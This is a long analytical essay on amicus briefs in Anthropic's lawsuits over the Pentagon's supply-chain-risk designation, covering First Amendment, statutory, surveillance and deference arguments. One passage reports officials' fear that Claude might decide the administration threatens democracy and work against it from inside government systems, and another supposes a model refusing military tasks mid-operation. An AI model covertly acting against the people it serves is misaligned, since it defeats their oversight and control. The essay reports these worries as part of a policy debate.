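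In the same footnote, the five groups argued that even ending the contract was "highly suspect." They cited *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), about a Kansas trash hauler who lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of reprisal even if they have no right to the contract. But the hauler's opinions had nothing to do with how he collected trash, while Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the Pentagon could use the product. The Court also told judges to weigh the government's interests as a buyer. The footnote is therefore much less convincing about the contract than about the designation.

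### Whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech

The compelled-speech claim rests on the premise that Claude is "fundamentally expressive." Anthropic's employees select Claude's training data and write its constitution and usage policy. The groups argued that Claude's answers and refusals therefore reflect human choices, much as a newspaper reflects its editors' choices. In their view, forcing Anthropic to remove a safeguard would make the company express something it does not believe.

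The basic rule comes from *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. The groups relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to apply that rule to software. That case concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social-media companies remove or rank posts, and the Court said that selecting and arranging other people's speech can itself be protected expression. The groups also cited a 2025 appeals-court decision that compared algorithms following "human editorial directions" with traditional media.

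None of these cases settles whether an AI model's answers are its developer's speech. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company hands its moderation decisions to a large language model. The same doubt applies to Claude. A newspaper editor sees an article before it is published, but nobody at Anthropic reads Claude's answers before users do, and the company cannot predict most of them.

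Much of what the Pentagon might do with Claude is also hard to regard as speech. In the groups' main example, Claude takes in intelligence, picks targets, chooses weapons and launches missiles with no human involved. Anthropic had good reasons to object to this, but a missile strike is not a statement by Anthropic. In another example, a Pentagon user asks whether it is patriotic to oppose the war in Iran, and Claude has to answer that everyone should support it. That would be compelled speech if any model output is, but the groups had no evidence that the Pentagon had asked for it.

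It is also unclear whether the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change the model. In remarks published by the Cato Institute, Thomas Berry, who directs its center for constitutional studies, wrote that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to "change its algorithm." But the Pentagon's central demand was for new contract wording, which a company can accept without retraining a model. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two restrictions on Pentagon systems.

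Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, thought that the Pentagon did need a different model. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) inferred from Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Gov that it would still refuse some requests, probably including some that crossed the red lines. If so, only retraining could have given the Pentagon what it wanted. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not published Claude Gov's constitution, so outsiders cannot check it.

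Even if the government did compel speech, it could try to justify this on national security grounds. The groups cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that courts do not relax their standards just because a law restricting speech serves national security. However, that case is not very encouraging for Anthropic, since the Court deferred to the government's judgment of the danger and upheld a law against giving terrorist organizations training and expert advice.

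Anthropic did not plead compelled speech as a separate claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, its complaint had five counts, and the only one under the First Amendment was for retaliation. This choice was probably wise, because a judge can find that officials punished a company for its chief executive's public statements without deciding whether a language model's answers are speech.

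### What the theory would mean for AI regulation

If a model's output counts as its developer's speech, a law aimed at the content of that output would usually have to survive strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail that test. A state that required chatbots to discourage suicide, for example, might have to defend the law as if it were dictating a newspaper's editorials. The state could still punish fraud and defamation, and a developer that claimed an answer as its own speech might find it harder to avoid liability if the answer falsely accused someone of a crime.

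Özden tried to avoid the question by arguing that writing Claude's constitution and training a model on it are themselves expressive, whoever "speaks" when the finished model answers a user. Özden compared this work to designing the wedding websites in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create sites that expressed a message she rejected. The argument would also close a gap in the groups' theory. If only the output is protected, the government could perhaps force Anthropic to hand over a retrained model and then run it itself, so the answers would no longer be Anthropic's speech.

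Özden used two imaginary laws from 2036 to illustrate the risks of giving AI training constitutional protection and of withholding it. The first, passed after robot bodyguards have shot bystanders, forbids anyone to train a civilian AI to kill people. Under Özden's theory, even that law would face strict scrutiny. The second, a "Patriotic AI Act", requires every model to support the current administration. Without constitutional protection for training, the government could make all AI models produce propaganda. Özden considered the second danger worse, and thought legislators could avoid the first by banning killing by robots instead of a kind of training. The manufacturer could then comply by adding a mechanical safety device, without changing the robot's values.

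That works for robots because killing is an act, but it works less well for a chatbot whose harmful act is its answer, such as encouragement to a suicidal teenager.

Özden also expected transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, to face only light review. This seems too optimistic. The five groups cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court treated a California law requiring social-media companies to report on their moderation policies as compelled speech. They also cited a March 4 ruling on California's law about the disclosure of AI training data. The judge accepted that the First Amendment applied to xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, but refused to block the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, later urged an appeals court to uphold that refusal and give governments "substantial leeway"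 to require transparency.

### The June version

The five groups filed again on June 17, while Lin was considering summary judgment. By then they had seen Michael's risk memorandum, the Pentagon's formal justification for the designation. FIRE (2026) and its partners quoted Michael's description of Anthropic's public statements as "openly hostile" and his complaint that the company had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department. The memorandum is much better evidence of retaliation than insults on social media, because it lists the company's speech among the official reasons for calling it a security risk.

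In June the groups also broadened their account of what the First Amendment protected. In March they had focused on Anthropic's choices in designing Claude. They now added "Anthropic's speech about those choices," so that the retaliation claim could succeed even if Lin doubted that Claude's answers were speech. They kept the compelled-speech argument but dropped the question about Iran. In March their lawyers had also asked Claude which tasks it would refuse and offered its answers as evidence of Anthropic's values. The groups replaced that passage with sworn declarations from Anthropic's staff, which were better evidence because a model's description of itself is a poor guide to how its makers designed it.

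The groups conceded slightly more about the Pentagon's freedom to choose contractors, changing "arguably has more leeway" to "generally has leeway." They moved their warning about surveillance, a separate section in March, into the argument about public debate. They added that even a judge on the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance had difficulty getting full accounts of the programs. They now ended the argument by insisting that the public must be able to discuss such technology "without fear of punishment."

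These changes made the June brief more useful to Lin, who had already found retaliation likely in March and would confirm it in August. The D.C. judges, however, rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim in September.

### What the ACLU and CDT said about surveillance

The ACLU and CDT called Anthropic's warnings about surveillance "laudable" and told the D.C. judges why the public needed to hear them. This argument has some legal value because the First Amendment gives its strongest protection to speech on matters of public concern. The two groups expressly left autonomous weapons aside. Other rights groups, including Access Now, refused to support either party.

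Most of their examples involve data the government buys. Smartphone apps and websites collect information about their users, and commercial brokers combine and sell it. In a January 2021 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. Military customers also bought data collected through a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. Several Pentagon agencies bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

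The brief's main example of what AI could add begins with a purchased file that shows the movements of thousands of phones but contains no names or phone numbers. AI could identify the owners faster than any human analyst and then add other information about them. The ACLU and CDT did not explain the matching step by step, but it could work like this:

1. A phone that spends every night at one address and most weekdays at a certain hospital probably belongs to someone who lives at that address and works at the hospital. A federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify a person.
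2. The agency searches utility or driver's-license records for the address and finds a name.
3. Browsing records and social-media posts fill in the person's interests and friends. In an example from the joint brief, FIRE and its partners described an agency inferring that someone belongs to a particular mosque. The person visits its website and responds to its posts, and the person's phone is there during services.
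4. The software repeats this for every phone in the file and produces a list of everyone who seems to attend the mosque.

The labor of doing this by hand once protected people even where the law did not.

AI surveillance can do harm when it makes mistakes as well as when it works. The system may give a visitor who stays with a friend for a month the friend's name, or count a plumber as a member of the mosque. The ACLU and CDT pointed out that American police had wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face-recognition software misidentified them.

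### What "lawful" covers

No federal statute clearly forbade the purchases in this example when the ACLU and CDT filed. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain data from communications companies, but it does not cover data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that its purchases also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Its 2016 manual allows officials to deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe they need it for their work, and defines that term to include anything the public can buy.

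The Constitution might forbid some of this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company, even though the suspect had shared them with the company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers the decision "narrow" and does not think it applies to purchases. The Supreme Court had not ruled on that question, so "untested" describes the purchases more accurately than "lawful." But an "all lawful uses" contract lets the Pentagon decide first what is lawful, and the people whose data it buys may never learn that they could object.

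The ACLU and CDT gave several reasons not to trust that interpretation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, government lawyers secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping program. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered only "relevant" records, on the theory that a few might prove useful later. When people sue over such programs, the government argues that they cannot prove it spied on them, and if that fails, it invokes the state secrets privilege.

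This history is a good reason to doubt that the word "lawful" provides much protection. It is weaker evidence about the Pentagon's plans for Claude, and the ACLU and CDT admitted that the public knows fairly little about how the government uses AI. They also paid little attention to the benefits of surveillance, such as finding foreign spies, which a judge would have to consider in deciding what served the public interest.

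### Why one company's refusal could matter

Like the OpenAI and Google employees, the ACLU and CDT supported a company's own limits because the law had gaps. A contractual ban on mass surveillance would apply even to data that the Pentagon was free to buy, but it would need to define mass surveillance clearly. In a footnote, the ACLU and CDT cited a report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One program under that act targets nearly 300,000 foreign people and organizations and captures the messages of Americans who communicate with them. The ACLU and CDT acknowledged that this raised "important questions" about where Anthropic's red line was.

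Anthropic's refusal alone could not prevent AI surveillance, since the Pentagon could buy a model from another company. Its public explanation may have had more effect than the refusal. Few Americans knew that the military bought their location data, and the dispute gave journalists and members of Congress a reason to ask about it. The employees argued that punishing Anthropic would keep other companies quiet. This argument best connects the surveillance argument to the retaliation claim, because it holds even for people who think Anthropic drew its red line in the wrong place.

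None of the groups wanted privacy to depend on companies for long. In a post about the case, EFF (2026) wrote that protecting people's privacy had fallen largely to Big Tech, which was "something no one wants, including Big Tech." When they announced their brief, the ACLU and CDT called on Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The law would apply no matter which company's model the Pentagon used.

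## Technology-policy writers, a law professor and a taxpayers' group

At 12:38 a.m. on March 12, twelve organizations and individuals, most of whom work on technology policy, filed the first amicus brief in the D.C. case. Anthropic had asked for a stay 83 minutes earlier, so the group had evidently written most of the brief in advance. They argued that Hegseth had not done what the law requires before excluding a supplier, and took no position on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that the law did not cover Anthropic's conduct at all. In April a taxpayers' group added free-market and constitutional arguments. Several of these supporters are on the political right, and one had helped write the Trump administration's AI policy.

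### The Foundation for American Innovation and its co-signers

Tim Hwang, general counsel of the Foundation for American Innovation, filed the March 12 brief. The foundation's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* describes the think tank as becoming "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future." Trump's energy secretary and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission appeared at its gala in November 2025. With those connections, the foundation has more to lose by opposing Hegseth than a group that regularly sues the administration, so its support for Anthropic is harder to dismiss as partisan.

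The brief's co-signers included the Institute for Progress and Roots of Progress, which promote faster technological progress; Fathom, which works on AI governance; ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology; Fifty Years, a venture-capital firm; and Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text. The individual co-signers were Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast; the China specialist Martin Chorzempa; the economist Alex Imas; Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden administration; and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser. When the group filed again on April 22, the brief was only 71 words longer. Three more people had joined, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse: Michael Sobolik, another China specialist, and Steve Newman and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, who both work at a nonprofit concerned with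 AI.

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Congress defined a supply-chain risk in Section 4713 "in technical, operational terms" and, in the wider 2018 act, preferred reducing risks to banning suppliers. It noted that officials may not infer a risk even from a supplier's foreign ownership alone, and concluded that Congress wanted concrete evidence about a product. It added that Anthropic was certain to win if Hegseth had skipped the steps the law requires before an exclusion, such as consultation, notice and written findings.

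On March 12, hardly anyone outside the Pentagon could know what Hegseth had put in writing. Anthropic told the court that it did not receive his formal determination until March 19. The group had anticipated this and asked the judges at least to make the Pentagon produce the documents it had when it acted, under seal if necessary, so that government lawyers could not invent better reasons later. Its complaint about notice was weaker, because the shortened procedure for urgent cases lets the Secretary act first and notify the supplier afterwards. But that procedure still requires him to find that less intrusive measures were unavailable, the requirement to which the group gave "special emphasis."

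The group wanted Anthropic to win on narrow grounds. It urged the judges to rule "in a way that preserves lawful Pentagon power," arguing that this power would last only if officials used it properly. That makes sense for a group with several China specialists, who would presumably want the Pentagon to keep a strong tool against Chinese suppliers.

### Why a former Trump adviser objected

Ball had been a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the Hoover Institution, he was the main staff drafter there of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. He was still in government when the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, though he had no part in the deal. He is also a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, so his signature and the foundation's are not fully independent.

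Ball published an essay against the designation on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced it. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes him calling the episode part of a "death rattle of the old republic." He explained his position at length that week to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in the podcast episode *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (Klein, 2026).

He agreed with the Pentagon on the issue that had started the dispute. He thought political leaders should decide when autonomous weapons are "ready for prime time," and that a ban on them "feels like a public policy more than it feels like a contract term." He did not think Anthropic's terms were as abnormal as officials claimed, since the same administration had accepted them the year before. But he thought that if the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon could cancel the contract and keep Claude out of the products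 of contractors such as Palantir, because otherwise it would still depend on Claude through them.

Ball could not accept the government telling a company, as he paraphrased it, "We're going to destroy your company." He comes from libertarian think tanks and distrusts state power. He thinks that giving an AI model its values is a philosophical and political act, and therefore a form of speech. In his view, if officials can ruin a company because they dislike those values, they are deciding which moral views an AI may have. He called this fascism, and said that carrying out the threat would be "a kind of political assassination." He wanted many companies to build models with different philosophies, and feared that the government's reasoning would lead to the nationalization of AI companies.

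Klein gave an example that should worry conservatives in particular. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might decide that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been built to oppose liberals and was therefore a supply-chain risk. Ball agreed that a government could reasonably distrust a model in this way and refuse to use it, but he thought it should do nothing more.

Ball objected most strongly to Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which he thought would threaten the company's existence but which turned out to have no legal effect. The Section 4713 designation that remained in force in D.C. was much closer to what Ball had called reasonable, since contractors could still use Claude outside Pentagon work. He could still consistently argue that Hegseth had to follow the statute to impose it. But his criticism applies more to the threat to destroy Anthropic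 than to the exclusion the D.C. judges were reviewing.

Ball was not defending the two restrictions either. He said that in Amodei's place he might have refused to sell Claude for these purposes until Congress had passed legal protections, because a government that has the technology will probably use it as it likes. He mainly criticized Anthropic for rushing into national-security work. He expects police departments to have autonomous lethal weapons one day. He accepts this if there are proper controls and a human who can be held liable, whereas the Catholic theologians would reject such weapons however well they worked.

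### Rozenshtein's reading of "adversary" and "sabotage"

Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota and is an editor of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He filed a brief in California on March 11 and in the D.C. case two days later. Another law professor, Simona Grossi of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, also filed a brief, according to LMU's *Censoring is Out. Bullying is In*.

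Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) set out the argument in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, published on March 2, before Anthropic sued. They had only the social-media posts to go on and assumed that Hegseth was using Section 3252 alone. That statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation.

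Congress did not define "adversary." Endrias and Rozenshtein inferred its meaning from the verbs that follow, such as "sabotage" and "subvert," which suggest someone hostile to the buyer. The history of both statutes supports this reading. Congress was worried about globalized supply chains when it wrote the first, and about companies such as China's Huawei and ZTE and Russia's Kaspersky when it wrote the second.

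They also inferred from the law's procedures that Congress probably had foreign enemies in mind when it wrote section 3252. The section gives a supplier no notice and no chance to respond, while the 2018 act normally gives it both. Congress, they argued, was unlikely to have provided the weaker protection in a law that reached more companies, including American ones with constitutional rights to fair treatment.

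Sabotage and subversion usually work because the victim does not know about them. A foreign supplier, for example, might hide a back door in a router to send copies of military messages abroad. The Army cannot respond to a back door it has not found. If an American supplier instead writes into the contract that the Army may not use its router for a certain purpose, the Army can negotiate over that term or buy another router. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two restrictions when it signed the 2025 agreement. In his brief, which Lima-Strong and Hendrix quote, Rozenshtein wrote that the threat Congress had in mind "bears no resemblance to the circumstances of this case."

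In the statute's definition, "deny" describes an effect of an adversary's hostile act. It does not make every denial a hostile act, though a Pentagon lawyer could argue that refusing to allow some uses does "deny" the military a function. If every denial counted, Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote, the statute would cover "any vendor limitation the Pentagon dislikes."

This account of Section 3252 is convincing, but it leaves out that the definition does not require secrecy. A supplier that openly threatened to switch off its product in the middle of a war would still endanger the military. Anthropic had made no such threat, so its openness is good evidence that it was not planning sabotage, but openness alone does not take a company outside the statute.

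The two writers found less direct support in other areas of law. In February the Supreme Court had refused to let Trump use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs, partly because no president had ever used it that way. They thought the novelty of designating an American company likewise counted against the Pentagon. But excluding one supplier is a much smaller step than taxing imports from most of the world, and only three justices joined the part of the opinion the writers relied on. In a closer precedent from 2021, a federal court in Washington blocked the Pentagon from labeling two Chinese technology companies, Luokung and Xiaomi, as military companies after finding that it had not adequately explained its decisions. Those cases concerned a different statute, but they show that judges will examine a Pentagon blacklist.

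### The strongest reading for the government

Section 4713, the statute at issue in the D.C. case, does not use the word "adversary" in its definition. The two definitions are similar, but their differences help the Pentagon.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 (California case) | Section 4713 (D.C. case) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
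| Intended effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |

A government lawyer can point out that the statute covers "any person," which includes an American company. Grammatically, "maliciously" applies only to introducing an unwanted function, so manipulating a product's design or operation need not be malicious. The statute also refers to a risk that someone "may" do this, and an official can see a risk without proof of a plan. Anthropic trains Claude and supplies new versions of it, so it could build one that refused certain military tasks, and the Pentagon might discover this only when it needed the answer. On this reading, Anthropic's insistence on limits matters because it suggests how the company might later use its control over the product.

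Endrias and Rozenshtein acknowledged that the government had "a real argument about reliability," because a supplier that can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. In August, Joel Thayer, who had filed the only brief supporting the government, called this problem "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026).

Some Trump officials told Klein they feared that Claude itself might conclude that the administration was a threat to democratic values and work against it from inside government systems. A model is presumably not a "person" under the statute, but the company that trained it is. Ball thought the problem was real and gave the government a good reason not to use Claude, although nobody yet knew how serious it was.

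Anthropic's supporters could answer, with good reason, that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something like sabotage, because judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. The facts also supported them, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on Pentagon systems. That is less reassuring about the next version of Claude than about the one already installed there. Rozenshtein's argument is therefore strong under Section 3252, while Section 4713 is a closer question, on which the D.C. judges later split 2–1.

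### The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for free markets and limited government, filed a brief in the D.C. case on April 22 and adapted it for the California case on June 16. An affiliated organization had earlier filed briefs on Postal Service accountability and against age checks on social media.

The foundation based its free-speech argument on a 2013 Supreme Court case about groups that received federal money to fight AIDS. Congress had required the groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to control what the groups said elsewhere. The foundation argued that the Pentagon could likewise consider Anthropic's limits when buying AI, and could have ended the contract over them, but the government could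 not cut the company off from unrelated work because of its opinions. It called Anthropic's view of the two uses "understandable" but did not argue that the Pentagon should have accepted it.

The foundation argued on free-market grounds that agencies get better and cheaper AI when companies compete on merit. It cited an Anthropic executive's statement that four civilian departments, including Treasury and Energy, had announced they would stop using Claude, and that a grocery chain, a drug company and several financial firms had become reluctant to deal with Anthropic. The foundation predicted higher prices and less innovation, and noted that in 2024 the United States had invested nearly 12 times as much in AI as China.

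Much of this harm came from Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's attempted boycott. The D.C. judges were not reviewing either one, so the argument fits the California case better.

The foundation read the statutes much as Rozenshtein did, but it made some claims that their wording does not support. It told the D.C. judges that Congress meant intentional acts "by an adversary during a time of war," although Section 4713 mentions neither an adversary nor wartime. Its best point was that, if "extract data" covers any extraction, a software company that collects performance records to find bugs could be a supply-chain risk.

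In June, when the statute did say "adversary," the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) told Lin that dictionaries "uniformly" define the word as a "hostile opponent." None of the three definitions it quoted contains that phrase. One is "an opponent; esp., opposing counsel," which would also fit the other side in a contract negotiation. The surrounding words in the statute support a narrow reading of "adversary" much better than the dictionaries do.

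The foundation's most ambitious argument was that a broad reading would make the statutes unconstitutional. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which may leave the details to officials only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from a 1928 Supreme Court decision. A law telling the Secretary to exclude suppliers with hidden back doors would easily meet this test, because a judge could check whether he had done so, but one telling him to exclude any supplier he disagreed with would leave the real decision to him. The foundation argued that if a contract dispute is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, Section 4713 is in effect the second kind of law.

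The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935. The foundation cited a 2025 decision to argue that Congress must give more guidance when officials can affect the whole economy, but in that case the Court upheld the law behind a program that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Even on the Pentagon's reading, both statutes require findings about necessity and less intrusive measures, and courts have approved vaguer instructions than these.

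But the foundation did not need the judges to strike anything down. When a statute has two plausible meanings and one would raise serious constitutional doubts, courts often choose the other. The argument therefore gives a judge who already finds "otherwise manipulate" ambiguous another reason to read it narrowly, but it would probably not persuade one who finds the words clear.

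## Former military leaders, security officials, judges, investors and unions

Retired generals and admirals, lawyers from Republican administrations, 149 former judges, a group of investors and a union of federal employees had all filed by March 17. Dobrygowski left them out when he described the coalition in April. Few were experts in AI, and they wrote mainly about how officials may use their power.

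### Former service secretaries and retired officers

Twenty-two former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed in the California case on March 10 and in the D.C. case two days later. They included Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who had directed the CIA and the National Security Agency, and Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina. The Decoder also names five former secretaries: Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro of the Navy, Frank Kendall and F. Whitten Peters of the Air Force, and Christine Wormuth of the Army.

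Three of the five secretaries had held the designation power themselves. Section 3252 gives it to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force as well as to the secretary of defense, and Wormuth, Del Toro and Kendall led those three services until January 2025. All five secretaries served Democratic presidents, so a defender of Hegseth could still dismiss them as partisans.

Like Rozenshtein, the group argued that Congress had meant the power for foreign adversaries. In passages that Lima-Strong and Hendrix quote, they wrote that using it on an American company was "extraordinary and unprecedented" and needed "firm grounding." They accused civilian leaders of using it as "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership."

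They thought Hegseth's conduct would harm the armed forces themselves, because a military "grounded in the rule of law is weakened, not strengthened" by actions without a legal basis. The public trusts the military partly because it expects commanders to obey the law, and the group feared that his conduct would erode that trust. Nobody can measure such an effect, and a dispute over a software contract is very different from an unlawful order on a battlefield. The claim deserves attention mainly because the people making it had spent decades asking troops to obey the law under pressure.

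They also argued that military readiness could suffer. In the long run, technology companies might avoid working with the Pentagon, leaving troops with worse equipment. In the short run, "sudden uncertainty" about a tool that many military platforms relied on could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations already under way, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The brief did not mention the war in Iran, which began shortly after Hegseth announced the designation. The day after the filing, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using "advanced AI tools" to sift data in the war, but did not name them.

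Because the Pentagon allowed six months for the phase-out, the short-term danger was smaller than the brief suggests, except for the contractors' tools that worried Microsoft. The war also helped the government's argument, since an official could reply that wartime is the worst time to depend on a supplier that insists on limits.

The group filed again in the D.C. case on April 22. The docket lists that brief under the former secretaries alone, though it is about as long as the earlier one. The retired officers may have dropped out, or the lawyers may have shortened the title.

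### Former security officials and Leon Panetta

A group calling itself Former Senior National Security Government Officials filed a larger brief in California on March 13 and in D.C. on March 16. The group included diplomats and intelligence professionals, according to MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'*. Seven signers belonged to the Society for the Rule of Law, an organization of mostly conservative lawyers, which listed them in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). Two of them were Peter Keisler, acting attorney general under George W. Bush, and Donald Ayer, deputy attorney general under George H. W. Bush. Their participation makes it harder to treat the former officials' opposition as a Democratic project. Another signer, Nuala O'Connor, once led the Center for Democracy and Technology, which filed the surveillance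 brief with the ACLU.

The officials said an agency is supposed to investigate a supplier and weigh the alternatives before deciding whether to exclude it. They accused Hegseth of reversing that order and called his approach "sentence first, verdict afterwards," the Queen of Hearts' rule in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Hegseth announced the designation three days before the date on Michael's risk memorandum, which supports their accusation.

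From this they concluded that the official reason was a pretext. In their April brief to the D.C. judges, they called the designation "punishment, not agency process," as quoted in the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War, D.C. Circuit* (2026). They relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the commerce secretary had said he wanted to ask about citizenship on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that the evidence did not match this explanation and sent the decision back to him.

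That precedent helps Anthropic, but the Court also said that judges may not reject an official's stated reason just because he had other reasons. Hegseth could have been angry at Anthropic and also sincerely worried that Claude might fail in an operation. The late paperwork is good evidence that he made up his mind early, but weaker evidence that he did not believe in the risk.

The officials added a constitutional argument that no other group adopted as its own. The Bill of Attainder Clause forbids laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial, and they argued that Hegseth had imposed such a punishment. The clause appears in the Constitution's list of limits on Congress, and courts have generally applied it only to legislation, though there is some logic in saying that a cabinet secretary should not be able to do by announcement what Congress cannot do by statute. The First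 Amendment and due process claims raised much the same objections and had far better precedents.

They also argued that the designation deserved no deference because it damaged national security. This argument is close to circular. Judges defer to officials on security because they doubt their own ability to say what helps or harms it, so they can't easily use their own opinion of the harm as a reason not to defer. The pretext argument avoids this problem because judges need to decide only whether an official believed what he wrote.

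Leon Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that studies the security risks of new technologies, filed a separate 34-page brief in the D.C. case on April 22. Panetta led the CIA and then, from July 2011, the Pentagon under Barack Obama. Congress had created the Section 3252 power that January, so he was among the first people to hold it. He was the only former defense secretary to sign a brief for Anthropic.

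### The federal employees' union

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest union of federal workers, filed in California on March 13. It called the case "the latest chapter in the Trump administration's concerted campaign" against supposed enemies. The former security officials used nearly the same phrase in a brief they filed the same day.

The union argued that the administration had repeatedly cited national security to justify retaliating against "labor unions, law firms, individuals, universities, and (now) AI companies," and called several of those justifications "hollow." Like the OpenAI and Google employees, it also warned that the designation would discourage people throughout the AI industry from speaking freely.

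The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) included itself in its list of targets. On March 27, 2025, Trump issued an order ending collective bargaining for most federal employees on national-security grounds. An accompanying White House fact sheet described some of the unions as "hostile" to his agenda. AFGE sued for retaliation and won a preliminary injunction from the federal district court where Judge Lin sits, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General leads multi-state brief in support of federal employees’ right* (2025). The government appealed. The union had no evident financial interest in Claude, but a ruling for Anthropic would have given it a useful precedent.

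In both disputes, the government used a security power against an organization and publicly complained about that organization's attitude. AFGE's case also shows why retaliation claims are hard to win. In August 2025, an appeals panel temporarily let Trump's order take effect because it concluded that he would probably have issued it whatever the unions had said. The Pentagon could similarly argue that it was reacting to a rejected contract term.

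If officials have applied the phrase "national security" to the teachers of medical students, payroll clerks and law firms on the union's list, a judge has less reason to assume that it reflects an expert assessment of danger. But a pattern of retaliation cannot prove what Hegseth intended in this case, and a judge has to rule on one designation at a time.

### Former judges on how far courts should defer

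On March 17, 149 former federal and state judges filed a brief in the D.C. case about the limits of judicial deference on national security. Judges often accept officials' judgment in this area instead of making their own, because they don't regularly read intelligence reports and won't be held responsible for an attack if they misjudge the risk. The government's chances depended heavily on how far this deference extended.

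The former judges filed their brief with the Democracy Defenders Fund, a nonprofit that has opposed the Trump administration in many lawsuits. Presidents and governors of both parties had appointed them, according to a CNN story that the television station KQ2 carried. Their lead lawyer, Gregg Costa, was also a former federal judge. Gibson Dunn (2026), Costa's law firm, summarized the brief as arguing that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception.

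The former judges began by arguing that the Constitution gives judges the duty of keeping the executive within the powers Congress has granted it. They wrote that this duty "does not go away" when officials claim to be acting under security statutes, in a passage that Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026) reprinted. If Congress limited a power in such a statute, someone other than the official using that power has to enforce the limit.

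MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026) summarizes their April brief as arguing that courts owe deference to the executive's judgments about facts but not to its interpretations of law. If Hegseth thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic will supply a version of Claude that refuses to help in the middle of an operation, a judge is poorly placed to say that the real chance is one in a hundred, or that one in ten is tolerable in a war. But whether a supplier "manipulates" a product by announcing in advance what it may not be used for is a question about the words Congress chose. A judge can answer it using a dictionary, the rest of the statute and the history of the law, without needing classified information.

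The former judges thought these ordinary methods clearly showed that a contract dispute with an agency does not make a company a supply-chain risk. They called the case "a straightforward challenge to unlawful agency action."

Finally, the former judges tried to reassure the court that ruling for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to fight with software it distrusted. They pointed out that nobody was asking for this and that Anthropic wanted only to "not be punished on its way out the door."

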